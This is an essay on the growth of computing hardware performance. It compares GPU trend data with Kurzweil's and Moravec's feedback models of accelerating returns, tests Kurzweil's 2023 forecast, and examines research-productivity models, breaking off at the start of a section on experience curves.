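Most AI systems run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which contain thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) fitted exponential curves to data on 102 NVIDIA GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. It used theoretical peak speeds, and launch prices not adjusted for inflation.

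| Measure | Growth per year | Growth per year, per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 62% | 41% |
| 32-bit operations per second | 51% | 31% |
| Memory capacity | 23% | 9% |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 8% |

The number of 16-bit operations a dollar could buy doubled about every two years, but the memory capacity or bandwidth it could buy doubled only every eight or nine. Programs that spend most of their time waiting for data from memory therefore improved much less than advertised chip speeds did.

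The speed of NVIDIA's best chips at 64-bit arithmetic, which some scientific calculations need, peaked in 2022 and then fell because NVIDIA prioritized the less precise arithmetic that AI uses. A physical limit did not cause the decline, since AMD's best chip of 2025 was about 63 times as fast as NVIDIA's at 64-bit arithmetic.

#### Gains from lower precision

A number with fewer bits is less precise, but a chip can process it faster. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise "Huang's law", a popular account of NVIDIA's progress, for mixing speeds at 16 bits with speeds at as few as 4, which gives almost double the growth they find. Their own 16-bit series has a milder form of the same problem, because it uses 32-bit speeds for the years before 2016, when NVIDIA's chips had no 16-bit hardware. Adding that hardware, along with special units for multiplying matrices, then raised the speed about tenfold.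 Without that step, average growth over the eighteen years would be roughly 43% a year instead of 62%.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports slower growth for a wider range of AI chips. Rahman reports 36% a year at 16-bit precision in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. Epoch AI estimates that raw operations per second grew only about 20% a year, before gains from matrix units and lower precision. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that such estimates give too much weight to chips few people use, and that separating matrix units from the rest understates progress.

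The speed at which a single chip can run trained AI models rose a thousandfold in ten years. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Dally (2023), NVIDIA's chief scientist, attributes very little of this increase to better transistors. Smaller number formats contributed a factor of about 16, more complex instructions 12.5, better manufacturing 2.5, and skipping zeros 2. Manufacturing alone would have increased speed by about 10% a year.

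Dally's energy figures help explain the two largest factors. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes about 18 times as much energy as multiplying two 8-bit ones. Fetching and decoding an instruction takes about 20 times as much energy as a single multiplication and addition, so a chip that handled one pair of numbers per instruction spent most of its energy on overhead. Newer instructions process a block of a matrix at once, which reduces the overhead to about a fifth of the energy used for the arithmetic.

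Neither kind of gain can continue for long. Removing the rest of the overhead would save only about a sixth of the energy, and designers who have already gone from 32 bits to 4 have few left to remove. But the overall pace had not slowed by June 2026. A summary of a talk by Dally in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026) gives a 5,000-fold gain in twelve years, still about one doubling a year. According to the summary, the causes include 4-bit numbers and packages with several pieces of silicon, but manufacturing is not a main one.

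#### Performance per dollar since 2023

Epoch AI's newest series largely corrects for precision by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half the size scores the same. The series weights chips by how much buyers spent on them each quarter and adjusts prices for inflation. By this measure, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% confidence interval for the annual growth rate is 36% to 66%.

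Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers spent most of their money on the H100 generation, and then roughly doubled each year as they moved to Blackwell. Twelve quarters with one large jump are not enough to establish exponential growth, but a longer comparison supports the same average. NVIDIA's GB300 of 2025 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 of 2016, which is a growth rate of 49% a year.

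The result depends partly on profit margins. Epoch AI prices NVIDIA's chips at what customers pay, but prices Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what those companies pay to obtain them, because they did not sell the chips directly. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e offered almost six times as much performance per dollar as the H100 in late 2025. If spending shifted towards such chips, average performance per dollar would rise even if no chip improved.

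#### Gains from spending

Purchases of AI computing power have grown much faster than performance per dollar. In Epoch AI's data, buyers spent about $3.8 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a sixteenfold increase. Performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold, so the computing power bought per quarter rose about fortyfold. That is about 5.3 doublings, four of which came from higher spending.

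Some measures of large AI computers also grew faster than others. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months, while their hardware cost doubled every year. Performance per dollar therefore rose by only about 26% a year.

Growth in total purchases of computing power has already slowed. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the amount that chip companies sell each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

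### Choosing the measure afterwards

A prediction in 2003 that processors would keep improving exponentially could have been judged right or wrong by 2010, depending on the measure. Clock speed had levelled off like an S-curve, but transistors per chip had kept growing. Total operations per second had also kept growing, because designers added cores.

Claims that growth is exponential or S-shaped can't be falsified if their defenders may choose the measure after seeing the results. A believer in exponential growth can switch from clock speed to operations per chip, then to operations at lower precision, and finally to all the computing power that companies buy. Each switch adds a new source of growth, and the last counts higher spending as better technology. A sceptic can instead pick a component that has stopped improving, because a technology as complicated as computing always has one.

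This criticism applies only partly to Kurzweil, who already preferred price-performance in 2001, before clock speed stalled. But in *How to Create a Mind* (2012), he wrote that the basic measures of price-performance and capacity for any information technology "follow amazingly precise exponential trajectories", a passage that Rieber quotes. By the time the book came out, disk space per dollar and memory per dollar were no longer following their earlier trends. Price-performance has stayed much closer to its exponential trend for computation than for storage.

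A testable forecast specifies its measure in advance. For example, someone could predict that an inflation-adjusted dollar will buy at least four times as many 16-bit operations per second in 2030 as in 2026, averaged over the AI chips sold each year. The right measure depends on what the forecast is for. A forecast of how much computing AI companies will have should include growth in spending, but a forecast of how fast the chips will improve should leave it out.

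## Models in which computation speeds up its own improvement

Kurzweil did specify a measure in advance. In "The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited", an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he gave a formula for the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, which predicted 10^16 around 2023. He also gave equations to explain why growth should follow such a formula.

The equations start from the fact that engineers use computers to design computers. Kurzweil (2004) points out in *Kurzweil's Law* that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but now use computers that fill in many details of the next generation's design. If better computers speed up the work of improving computers, growth feeds on itself. Depending on the feedback's strength, growth can be slower than exponential, exponential, or fast enough to reach infinity in a finite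 time.

### Kurzweil's exponential and double exponential

Let V be the power of computers, in calculations per second per unit of cost, and let W be the world's knowledge of how to design and build them. Kurzweil's appendix links the two as follows, where c₁ and c₂ are constants:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

In the first equation, doubling knowledge doubles the computing power that a given sum buys. In the second, doubling that power doubles the rate at which knowledge grows. Substituting the first into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, the exponential equation with a growth rate of c₁c₂. Knowledge therefore grows as W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), and computing power grows in proportion to it.

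Kurzweil considers the first equation conservative because inventions often multiply one another's effects. For example, a new type of circuit, better wiring on the chip and a faster algorithm each multiply V, regardless of which of the others engineers already use.

But a constant growth rate did not match the shrinking doubling time that Kurzweil had found in his data on 49 calculators and computers: three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by 2001. To explain the acceleration, he added the resources that people devote to computation, N, and assumed that they grow exponentially:

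N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV

Substituting again gives dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W. This is the double exponential equation, with a growth rate that starts at c₁c₂c₃ and grows exponentially at the rate c₄. The percentage growth of knowledge is proportional to resources, N, so doubling N halves the time knowledge takes to double.

This proportionality lets us check the explanation against Kurzweil's own figures. If the doubling time fell from three years around 1930 to one year around 2000, N should have roughly tripled. Kurzweil put the resources available for computation at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005. A third of that is more than $300 billion a year, far more than anyone spent on computation in 1930, when the best machines were mechanical. Spending must have grown many times faster than the equations allow, so if the equations were right, progress would have sped up far more than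 it did. The equations would fit better if each additional dollar produced less new knowledge than the last, a possibility that economists who study research effort take seriously.

Kurzweil also derives a double exponential without outside resources, by analogy with the value of a network. Bob Metcalfe, who invented the Ethernet standard for connecting computers, proposed that the value of a network with n users is proportional to n². Kurzweil thinks this is too high, since the Internet would not become twice as valuable to him if it doubled in size. He takes the value to each user as proportional to log n, which makes the total proportional to n log n. Adding a term of this form to the growth of knowledge gives:

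dW/dt = W + W ln W

The appendix mistakenly gives the solution as W = exp(e^t). The derivative of exp(e^t) is e^t × exp(e^t), which equals W ln W because e^t = ln W. The printed solution therefore satisfies dW/dt = W ln W, which omits the first term of the full equation. To solve the full equation, let u = ln W. Then du/dt = 1 + u, so if W starts at 1, u = e^t − 1 and W = exp(e^t − 1). *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) gives this solution.

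The slip does not matter much, because the growth is doubly exponential either way. The analogy is a bigger weakness, because Kurzweil gives no reason why the speed at which engineers learn to build computers should follow the same formula as the value of a network to its users.

### Moravec's variants

The roboticist Hans Moravec worked through a set of feedback models six years before Kurzweil's book. He named them after Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who used the term "technological singularity" for the point when machines more intelligent than people take over technological progress. In mathematics, a singularity can be a date when a formula's value becomes infinite, and Moravec wanted to know which assumptions produce one.

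Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumes that each addition to knowledge (W) multiplies computing power (V), so V = e^W in units that make all the constants equal to 1. If a fixed number of people do all the research at a steady pace, dW/dt = 1. Then W = t and V = e^t, which is an ordinary Moore's law.

This version, in which computers do none of the research, produces the same exponential curve as Kurzweil's first model, in which they do all of it. A long record of exponential growth therefore cannot show whether computers speed up their own improvement.

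If computers do all the research instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, then dW/dt = V = e^W. Rearranging gives e^(−W)dW = dt, and integrating gives V = −1/t, where t is negative and computing power, V, becomes infinite at t = 0. V doubles each time the remaining time halves, as in the population formula of 1960.

Moravec thought a mixture was most realistic, with people working at a steady pace while computers contribute more and more, so dW/dt = 1 + V. The solution is V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), again for negative t. To convert this to years, suppose that people working alone would double computing power every two years. Then V = 1/(2^(s/2) − 1) when s years remain before the singularity, and V is the ratio of the computers' contribution to research to the people's.

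| Years left | Computers' contribution (people's = 1) | Doubling time at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 23 months |
| 4 | 0.33 | 18 months |
| 2 | 1 | 12 months |
| 1 | 2.4 | 7 months |
| One month | 34 | 3 weeks |

Ten years before the singularity, the doubling time has shortened by less than one month, which nobody could detect in data as irregular as the historical record. Computers do not contribute as much as people until two years before the singularity, which is exactly one original doubling time.

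Moravec thought that V = e^W was too optimistic. The effects of independent inventions may well multiply, but much new knowledge makes old knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, and searching a growing body of knowledge takes more computation. He tried weaker assumptions, such as V = exp(√W) and V = exp(W^(1/4)), and the singularity remained until he weakened the relation to V = W.

He also tried V = W². The power of each computer and the number of computers might both be proportional to knowledge, which would make their total power proportional to the square of knowledge. If people contribute too, dW/dt = 1 + W². The solution is W = tan t, so V = tan² t, and both become infinite at t = π/2.

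In 1999, Moravec could not solve the cases between V = W and V = W², and he speculated that they might produce growth too fast for any computer to calculate. In 2003 he found no such growth. The equation dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), with x starting at 1, has the solution x = (n/(n − t))^n, which becomes infinite at t = n. This singularity occurs at t = 1 for an exponent of 2 and at t = 100 for an exponent of 1.01. It comes later as the exponent approaches 1 and disappears only when the exponent is exactly 1.

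### The feedback exponent

The equation already used for hyperbolic growth covers most of these cases, with knowledge as the quantity that grows:

dW/dt = cW^a

The power a is the feedback exponent. The percentage growth rate is cW^(a − 1), which falls as knowledge accumulates if a is below 1 and rises if a is above 1. If W starts at 1 and a is not 1, the solution is W = [1 + (1 − a)ct]^(1/(1 − a)). For a above 1, W becomes infinite at t = 1/(c(a − 1)), when the expression in square brackets reaches zero.

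Suppose c is 0.35, the starting growth rate in the earlier comparison of exponential and hyperbolic curves. An exponent of 0.9 illustrates growth when the exponent is below 1.

| Feedback exponent | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 28.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 202 | about 1,000 |
| 1 | 33 | 1,097 | about 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 74 | 169,000 | infinite |

Over 28.6 years, the doubling time lengthens from two years to about four if the exponent is 0.9, and shrinks to zero if the exponent is 1.1.

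If computing power V is proportional to W^b, and the speed of discovery is proportional to V^d, then the exponent a equals b × d, so strong returns in one relationship can offset weak returns in the other. In Moravec's case of V = W², b is 2 and d is 1, so a is 2. If doubling computing power sped up discovery by only 41%, d would be one half, a would be 1, and the model would have no singularity.

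Growth is exponential only if the product is exactly 1, and nothing in the equations keeps it there. This is a serious weakness of feedback as an explanation for steady exponential growth, since two unrelated quantities would have to cancel out by coincidence. But growth can still look exponential for a long time if the exponent is slightly different from 1. With an exponent of 1.01, the growth rate rises by only 15% while W increases a millionfold.

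Kurzweil's figures for the twentieth century imply an exponent of about 1.04. Under this equation, the doubling time changes by the same amount every year. In his figures, it fell from three years around 1930 to one year around 2000, so at that rate it would reach zero around 2035. The doubling times that Kurzweil used to support a double exponential would therefore also support a hyperbola that becomes infinite within his planning horizon of 2045.

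#### A test for any feedback model

A general test shows whether growth reaches infinity in finite time, even in models that are not simple power laws. Let V(W) be the rate at which knowledge grows when its level is W. Adding a small amount dW takes a time of dW/V(W), so the total time needed to reach infinity is the integral of dW/V(W) from today's W to infinity. If the integral is finite, knowledge becomes infinite on a definite date. Otherwise it stays finite at every date.

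For V = W, the integral is ln W, which grows without limit, so there is no singularity. For V = W^a with a above 1, starting from W = 1, the integral is 1/(a − 1), which is finite, so there is a singularity.

Moravec explored the cases in between, where dW/dt rises only slightly faster than in proportion to W. The equation dW/dt = W(1 + ln W), which is the same as Kurzweil's network equation, has no singularity. Squaring the bracket changes the solution to exp(t/(1 − t)), which is infinite at t = 1. In the first case, the tenth doubling takes roughly a tenth as long as the first, and the hundredth roughly a hundredth as long. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings would take infinitely long. With the bracket squared, the doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/4, 1/9, …, and their sum is finite.

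Kurzweil's conclusion that knowledge stays finite therefore depends on taking the value of a network to each user as log n rather than (log n)². No existing measurement of knowledge is nearly precise enough to distinguish the two.

### What the equations take for granted

#### A unit of knowledge

Engineers can measure computing power (V) in calculations per second, but there is no unit for the world's knowledge of computer design (W). Kurzweil's and Moravec's equations could therefore describe the same inventions and differ only in how they measure knowledge. Kurzweil's V = c₁W in effect defines a unit of knowledge as whatever adds a fixed amount of computing power, while Moravec's V = e^W defines it as whatever multiplies computing power by a fixed factor.

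Eliminating W and writing the growth rate of V in terms of V alone partly solves this problem. For example, in Moravec's model with computers doing all the research, dV/dt = e^W × dW/dt = V × V, so the exponent for V is 2.

| Model | Growth of computing power, dV/dt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, constant resources | c₁c₂V | Exponential |
| Moravec, V = e^W, people only | V | Exponential |
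| Moravec, V = e^W, computers only | V² | Infinite at a definite date |
| Moravec, V = e^W, people and computers | V + V² | Exponential at first, then infinite at a definite date |
| Moravec, V = W², people and computers | 2√V(1 + V) | Slower than exponential at first, then infinite at a definite date |

The exponent depends on whether one tracks V or W. In the last model, it approaches 2 for W but 1.5 for V. Both become infinite on the same date, so the choice between them cannot create or remove a singularity. The choice does affect what people mean when they call the growth of knowledge exponential. In Moravec's model with people only, computing power grows exponentially while knowledge grows linearly.

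#### Computation as the only input

Under dW/dt = c₂V, doubling computing power doubles the speed of discovery, even if the number of engineers, laboratories and factories stays the same. This might be roughly true of checking a circuit design in simulation, but it is much less plausible for developing a new manufacturing process, where engineers have to make test wafers and measure them. Such steps limit the gain from faster computers, just as the sequential part of a program limits the gain from extra cores. Once research approaches that limit, the feedback stops. AI systems that do research could make the premise more realistic than it was in 2005, but only to the extent that they also speed up the slowest steps.

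Adding N makes Kurzweil's model more realistic, but it creates an inconsistency. He wrote in 2004 that people devote more resources to a technology as it becomes more effective, so N should depend on W, yet in his equations it depends only on time. Sandberg makes this criticism in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010). If knowledge raised resources even slightly, say in proportion to W^0.1, then dW/dt would be proportional to W^1.1 and the double exponential would become a hyperbola, so Kurzweil's verbal argument implies a singularity that his equations leave out.

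In a model by the economist Michael Kremer, included in Sandberg's survey, technology grows in proportion to its own level multiplied by the number of people, and the number of people depends on how many the technology can feed. With a fixed population, technology would grow exponentially. But because technology also increases the population, the population grows in proportion to its own square, and both technology and population become infinite at a definite date.

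#### No time for building and testing

In all these equations, new knowledge immediately improves computers, and better computers immediately speed up research. In practice, engineers first have to design, manufacture and install the better computers. In 2004, Kurzweil put the interval between chip generations at about two years.

Any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity. If today's research uses computers built with the knowledge of two years ago, the rate of discovery over the next two years depends only on knowledge people already have. That knowledge is finite, so the total will still be finite two years from now, and the same reasoning applies to every later period. Growth can still be extremely fast, because with a feedback exponent of 1.1 and a high level of W, the logarithm of W can rise by up to about 10% during each delay, which is double exponential growth.

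A singularity therefore requires the delay to shrink towards zero as technology improves. In Moravec's mixed model, computing power is doubling every three weeks a month before the singularity. To keep up, manufacturers would have to design, build and install a new generation of chips in less time than it now takes to process a batch of wafers.

#### No ceiling

None of the equations limits how much there is to learn. Sandberg considers the possibility that nature contains only a finite number of useful facts and that the remaining ones become harder to find, in which case knowledge grows along a logistic curve. A limit would also keep a hyperbolic model from reaching infinity, while barely changing its early growth.

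### Whether an infinite result refutes a model

Kurzweil knew that his equations could produce a singularity. His appendix shows that W becomes infinite under dW/dt = W^a for any a above 1, and derives a similar result for dW/dt = C^W. *Singularity as phase transition* (2011) notes that he promptly dismisses these results. Kurzweil found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and thought the double exponential fit the data better.

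The objection that resources are finite also applies to the double exponential. Extended to 2100, Kurzweil's fitted formula gives about 10^58 calculations per second for $1,000, which finite matter and energy would presumably rule out too. If a formula can be useful despite absurd values a century ahead, an infinite value is not enough reason to reject the alternative model.

The economists Hakenes and Irmen took a stricter position than Kurzweil. As Sandberg reports, they held that under a plausible law of growth, knowledge should not be infinite at any future date or zero at any past date. A feedback exponent above 1 makes knowledge infinite at a finite future date, while an exponent below 1 makes it zero at a finite past date when the equation is run backwards. Only an exponent of exactly 1 meets both conditions, so they concluded that knowledge has to grow exponentially.

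Sandberg replies that no simplified model has to hold for all time. A formula with a singularity can describe growth accurately until some factor it omits becomes important. Newton's law of gravity gives an infinite force between two point masses at zero distance, but astronomers still use it to predict the orbits of planets. On this view, a singularity shows where a growth model stops applying, and one should judge the model by how well it fits the past and present.

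This reply defends the equations convincingly, but it weakens the forecasts people draw from them. If an omitted factor will eventually take effect, the predicted date of the singularity is useful only to someone who knows when it will do so. World population fell behind its hyperbola decades before the formula's predicted singularity. A feedback model of computing could fail just as early, while technology is still unremarkable.

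Sandberg compares models from economics, population studies and AI, and finds that even slightly increasing returns produce explosive growth in many of them. He adds that researchers who expect a singularity are more likely to fit models that contain one. The number of such models is therefore weak evidence of how likely a singularity is, and their relevance depends on whether any real technology has the increasing returns they assume.

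A 1985 model by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff shows how little the timing of a singularity, the point at which growth becomes infinite, can depend on spending. Solomonoff assumed that AI systems would join a fixed number of human computer scientists once they reached roughly human ability. The growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to the size of this combined community, and a constant budget buys more AI systems as they get cheaper. In one example, computing power per dollar doubles every four years when only humans work on it. If the budget initially adds as many AI researchers each year as there are humans, the singularity comes in under five years. If it adds only 1% as many, the singularity comes after 21 to 22 years, so a budget a hundred times smaller delays it by only about 17 years. But the result assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as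 fast, and that each new AI system starts contributing at once.

### Kurzweil's forecast for 2023

Kurzweil's fitted formula gives the number of calculations per second per $1,000, S, as:

log₁₀ S = 6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

For 1900 it gives 10^(−5) calculations a second, or about one a day. For 2000 it gives about 2.5 billion a second, and for 2023 slightly more than 10^16. The doubling time shrinks from four years in 1900 to fourteen months in 2000 and eleven months in 2023.

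Kurzweil chose 10^16 calculations per second because he thought that would be enough to reproduce the functions of every region of a human brain. He estimated that simulating every neuron in detail would take 10^19. By his formula, needing a thousand times more computation delays the date by less than nine years, to 2031. The formula also predicts that one cent would buy 10^16 calculations per second around 2037, and that $1,000 would buy 10^26 by around 2049, as much as ten billion human brains.

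Whether $1,000 bought 10^16 calculations per second in 2023 depends on how precise a calculation must be. The GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card that cost about $1,600, was among the cheapest sources of computation that year. NVIDIA published the card's peak speeds for several kinds of arithmetic.

| What counts as a calculation | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Shortfall from 10^16 | Year in which the formula reached this level |
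|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic | 5.2 × 10^13 | 194 times | 2015 |
| 16-bit, in matrix units | 2.1 × 10^14 | 48 times | 2017 |
| 8-bit, in matrix units | 4.1 × 10^14 | 24 times | 2018 |
| 4-bit, in matrix units | 8.3 × 10^14 | 12 times | 2019 |
| 4-bit, counting skipped zeros | 1.7 × 10^15 | 6 times | 2020 |

The forecast was too high at every precision. The shortfall is smallest in the last row, but that row's figure includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips, and it applies only to programs whose numbers contain enough zeros in the right places. Kurzweil's formula uses constant dollars, and American consumer prices rose by somewhat more than half between 2005 and 2023. Adjusting for inflation would reduce each shortfall by about a third, leaving a factor of four in the last row and more than a hundred in the first.

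Lower-precision arithmetic closes only part of the gap. A brain may not need 32-bit arithmetic, but the RTX 4090 performs 4-bit calculations only 16 times as fast as 32-bit ones, or 32 times as fast when it skips zeros. Kurzweil had counted on neural-network calculations being at least a hundred times cheaper.

Kurzweil's later data also fall short of his forecast. In *AI escape velocity*, an interview with the investment firm Bessemer Venture Partners, he describes a chart of computation per constant dollar from 1939 to 2023. It ends with a Google computer at 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.3 × 10^14 for $1,000. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) identifies the computer as the TPU v5e, one of Google's AI chips, and notes that it missed the forecast by two orders of magnitude. In a TED talk transcribed by The Singju Post, Kurzweil mentions a newer NVIDIA chip at half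 a trillion calculations per second. That would still be about a twentieth of what he forecast for 2023.

He has also changed his description of the trend. In 2001 he stressed that the price-performance of computation did not form a straight line on a logarithmic graph. He later told Science Friday that it does, which means a constant growth rate. His figures for 1939 and 2023 imply an almost 20-quadrillion-fold increase, or 54 doublings in 84 years. The average doubling time is about nineteen months, much longer than the eleven months his formula required by the end of the period.

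#### Why some charts still look on trend

*Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* (2023) concluded, in contrast, that Kurzweil's curve had held up through 2023. The post added an AMD graphics card to his chart, the RX 7600, which cost $270 and performed 21.5 trillion 32-bit calculations per second. That is 8 × 10^13 calculations per second for $1,000, less than a hundredth of the formula's value. A table in the post labels this speed and the RTX 4090's 32-bit speed as 8-bit, which understates the RTX 4090's 8-bit speed by a factor of eight. A commenter on the post supplied the correct figures, but even with those, the RTX 4090 reaches only 1/24 of the forecast.

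The card can look close to the trend because the chart covers such a large range. Kurzweil's formula rises by 21 powers of ten between 1900 and 2023, and a hundredfold error spans only two. On a chart half a metre tall, the card would be less than five centimetres below the trend.

Jurvetson's *The Moore's Law Update for 128 years* (2024) has gridlines a hundredfold apart, so errors of this size are just as hard to see. He reports that computation per dollar has improved by a factor of 10^21 in 128 years, an average doubling time of 22 months, and he advises businesses to plan on another twenty years of the same. The newest chips are as high on his chart as they are partly because of 8-bit arithmetic. On the RTX 4090, switching from 32 bits to 8 gives three doublings, equal to almost six years of progress at the chart's average rate. One of the last points is a prediction for 2026.

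#### Slower growth instead of faster growth

Kurzweil's forecast depended on progress continuing to accelerate, but the lack of acceleration explains only a small part of its error. Most of the error came from growth that was slower than the rate his formula gives for 2005. If computing power per dollar had kept growing at that rate, it would have reached about 3 × 10^15 in 2023 and 10^16 two years later. After adjusting for inflation, getting from the formula's level for 2005 to the RTX 4090's 32-bit speed took about eleven doublings in eighteen years, or one every twenty months. The formula's doubling time was fourteen months in 2005 and became shorter every year after that.

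The calculation assumes that the formula was accurate for 2005, but other evidence supports its result. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) took account of new types of chip and of cloud computing. They found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly but that the decline had slowed since the mid-2010s.

No single feedback exponent fits both periods. Kurzweil's doubling times for the twentieth century imply an exponent of about 1.04, while growth from the level his formula gives for 2005 to the RTX 4090 implies about 0.9. Either the strength of the feedback changed, or something other than feedback drove much of the growth in at least one period.

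The 2023 post argues that studies of recent chips find slow growth because they cover only one type of technology, and that a new type could bring computing back to the curve. It estimates that price-performance would improve about tenfold by 2030 at the recent exponential rate and about a thousandfold on the faster curve. But the gap had grown by late 2025, since Kurzweil's formula rises more than eightfold from early 2023 to then, while Epoch AI's series for performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold. Computing power per dollar would have to rise about 7,000-fold from the RTX 4090's 8-bit performance in 2023 to return to the formula by 2030, doubling every six or seven months.

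## Growth driven by rising research effort and production

Since the early 1970s, chip companies have funded more and more research and made more and more chips. If both research and production grew exponentially, they could explain exponential progress in computing even if better computers did nothing to speed up research. Feedback can also act alongside this growth in research and production, because better computers bring in money for research and may automate part of it.

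### Eighteen times as much research

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measured how much research Moore's law required. It added up the research and development spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, then divided each year's total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree to get the number of skilled workers the money could have hired.

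Measured this way, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year. Meanwhile, the number of transistors per chip kept doubling about every two years, a continuous growth rate of 35% a year. Research productivity, the percentage improvement per unit of effort, therefore fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level.

Bloom and colleagues assumed a constant growth rate of 35% a year instead of measuring growth in each year. If growth has slowed, research productivity has fallen further than they estimated. Research effort is harder to measure, because companies such as Samsung and IBM also do research on many other products. Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate how much of these companies' research concerned semiconductors. Effort rose 8-fold by their strictest count and 26-fold by their broadest. Intel's effort alone rose 347-fold, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's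 research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects its growth from a start-up into a very large company.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a blog post about the study, finds the result unsurprising. By its count, chips are now 32 million times as dense as in 1970, so researchers who once had to get from one to two times the 1970 density now have to get from 32 million to 64 million times. Measured as transistors added per researcher, research productivity has risen by a factor of roughly 190,000, on the figures from Bloom and colleagues. Bloom and colleagues accept that their measure is a matter of definition, and say that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. That is the relevant question here, so their percentage measure is the right one to use.

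### How quickly research gets harder

Bloom and colleagues summarize the relationship between effort and progress in one equation. Let A be the level of the technology, here transistors per chip, and let A′ be the speed at which it rises, so that A′/A is the percentage growth rate. Let S be research effort, in units that make the constant equal to 1. Then:

A′/A = S × A^(−b)

The exponent b describes how quickly research gets harder as the technology advances. If b is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep A growing exponentially forever. If b is positive, A^(−b) shrinks as A rises, so research effort S has to grow as fast as A^b to keep the percentage growth rate of A constant. The growth rate of effort must then equal b times the growth rate of the technology. With effort growing at 6.8% a year and transistor counts at 35%, b is 6.8/35, or about 0.2.

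With this value of b, each doubling of the transistor count requires about 15% more effort than the one before, since 2^0.2 is about 1.15. Over the 22 or so doublings between 1971 and 2014, these increases compound to roughly the rise in effort that Bloom and colleagues measured. Using their strictest count of effort would lower b to 0.14, and using their broadest would raise it to 0.22.

For the whole American economy, they estimate a b of 3.4, so each doubling of productivity makes the next one more than ten times as hard. Chip research is therefore unusually rewarding. Its research productivity has still fallen faster than the economy's, because the industry went through so many doublings that small increases in difficulty added up.

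This model explains steady exponential growth more easily than pure feedback does, because a feedback model needs an exponent of exactly 1, whereas growth in this model returns to a steady rate after a disturbance. If growth jumped to 50% a year, research would get harder by 10% a year (0.2 × 50%) while effort grew by only 6.8%, so growth would slow. If growth dropped to 20%, research would get harder by only 4% a year, so growth would speed up. In both cases growth would drift back towards about 34%, and a small gap would halve in roughly ten years. But the model takes the exponential growth of effort as given, so it doesn't explain why companies kept spending more.

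### Constant effort, and effort supplied by computers

If effort stops growing, the equation becomes A′ = S × A^(1 − b) with S fixed. This has the same form as a feedback model with an exponent of 0.8, and the percentage growth rate falls over time. If A starts at 1 and initially grows at 35% a year, the solution is A = (1 + 0.07t)^5.

| Years after effort stops growing | Level of technology | Level if effort had kept growing | Doubling time at that moment |
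|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 years |
| 10 | 14 | 33 | 3.4 years |
| 20 | 80 | 1,097 | 4.8 years |
| 40 | 792 | 1.2 million | 7.5 years |

This equation sets no ceiling on A, which eventually passes any given level. On a logarithmic chart, however, the curve bends over much as an S-curve does, so a freeze in research budgets could easily be mistaken for the approach of a physical limit. If research effort kept growing, but at only 2% a year, the technology's growth would settle at 10% a year (2%/0.2), which is still exponential, with a doubling time of seven years.

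The opposite happens if computers do all the research and their contribution is proportional to A. Replacing S with A then makes A′ proportional to A^(2 − b). If b is below 1, this exponent is above 1 and growth is hyperbolic. With b at 0.2, each doubling of A doubles the research effort and makes research 15% harder, so the growth rate rises by 74%. If growth starts at 35% a year, A would become infinite in less than four years.

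The calculation ignores factories, test wafers and every other source of delay, so the date it gives is not a realistic forecast. But research productivity in this example falls by 13% with every doubling until the singularity, which shows that feedback can accelerate growth even while research productivity falls. For chips, this happens if research effort rises by more than about 15% with each doubling.

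Some of the extra researchers may duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number may less than double the flow of ideas. To allow for this, Bloom and colleagues checked their results with research effort raised to the power of 3/4. This lowers b to about 0.15 but leaves the conclusion about feedback unchanged, because the exponent is 1 + 0.75 − 0.15 = 1.6, which is still well above 1.

A b of 0.2 is also compatible with computers having helped chip research in the past. Bloom and colleagues note that a useful discovery in another field, such as materials science, would raise research productivity in their data. Cheaper computers and better design software would do the same. Suppose that each doubling made the problems 50% harder, while better computers made each researcher 30% more productive. The effort required would then rise by about 15% (1.5/1.3 ≈ 1.15). The data would look the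 same if the problems had become only 15% harder and computers had not helped.

### Experience curves

Companies also learn by making things. In 1936, Theodore Wright found in a study of aircraft manufacturing that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. This rule is the experience curve, also known as Wright's law. If C is the cost of a unit and X is cumulative production, then:

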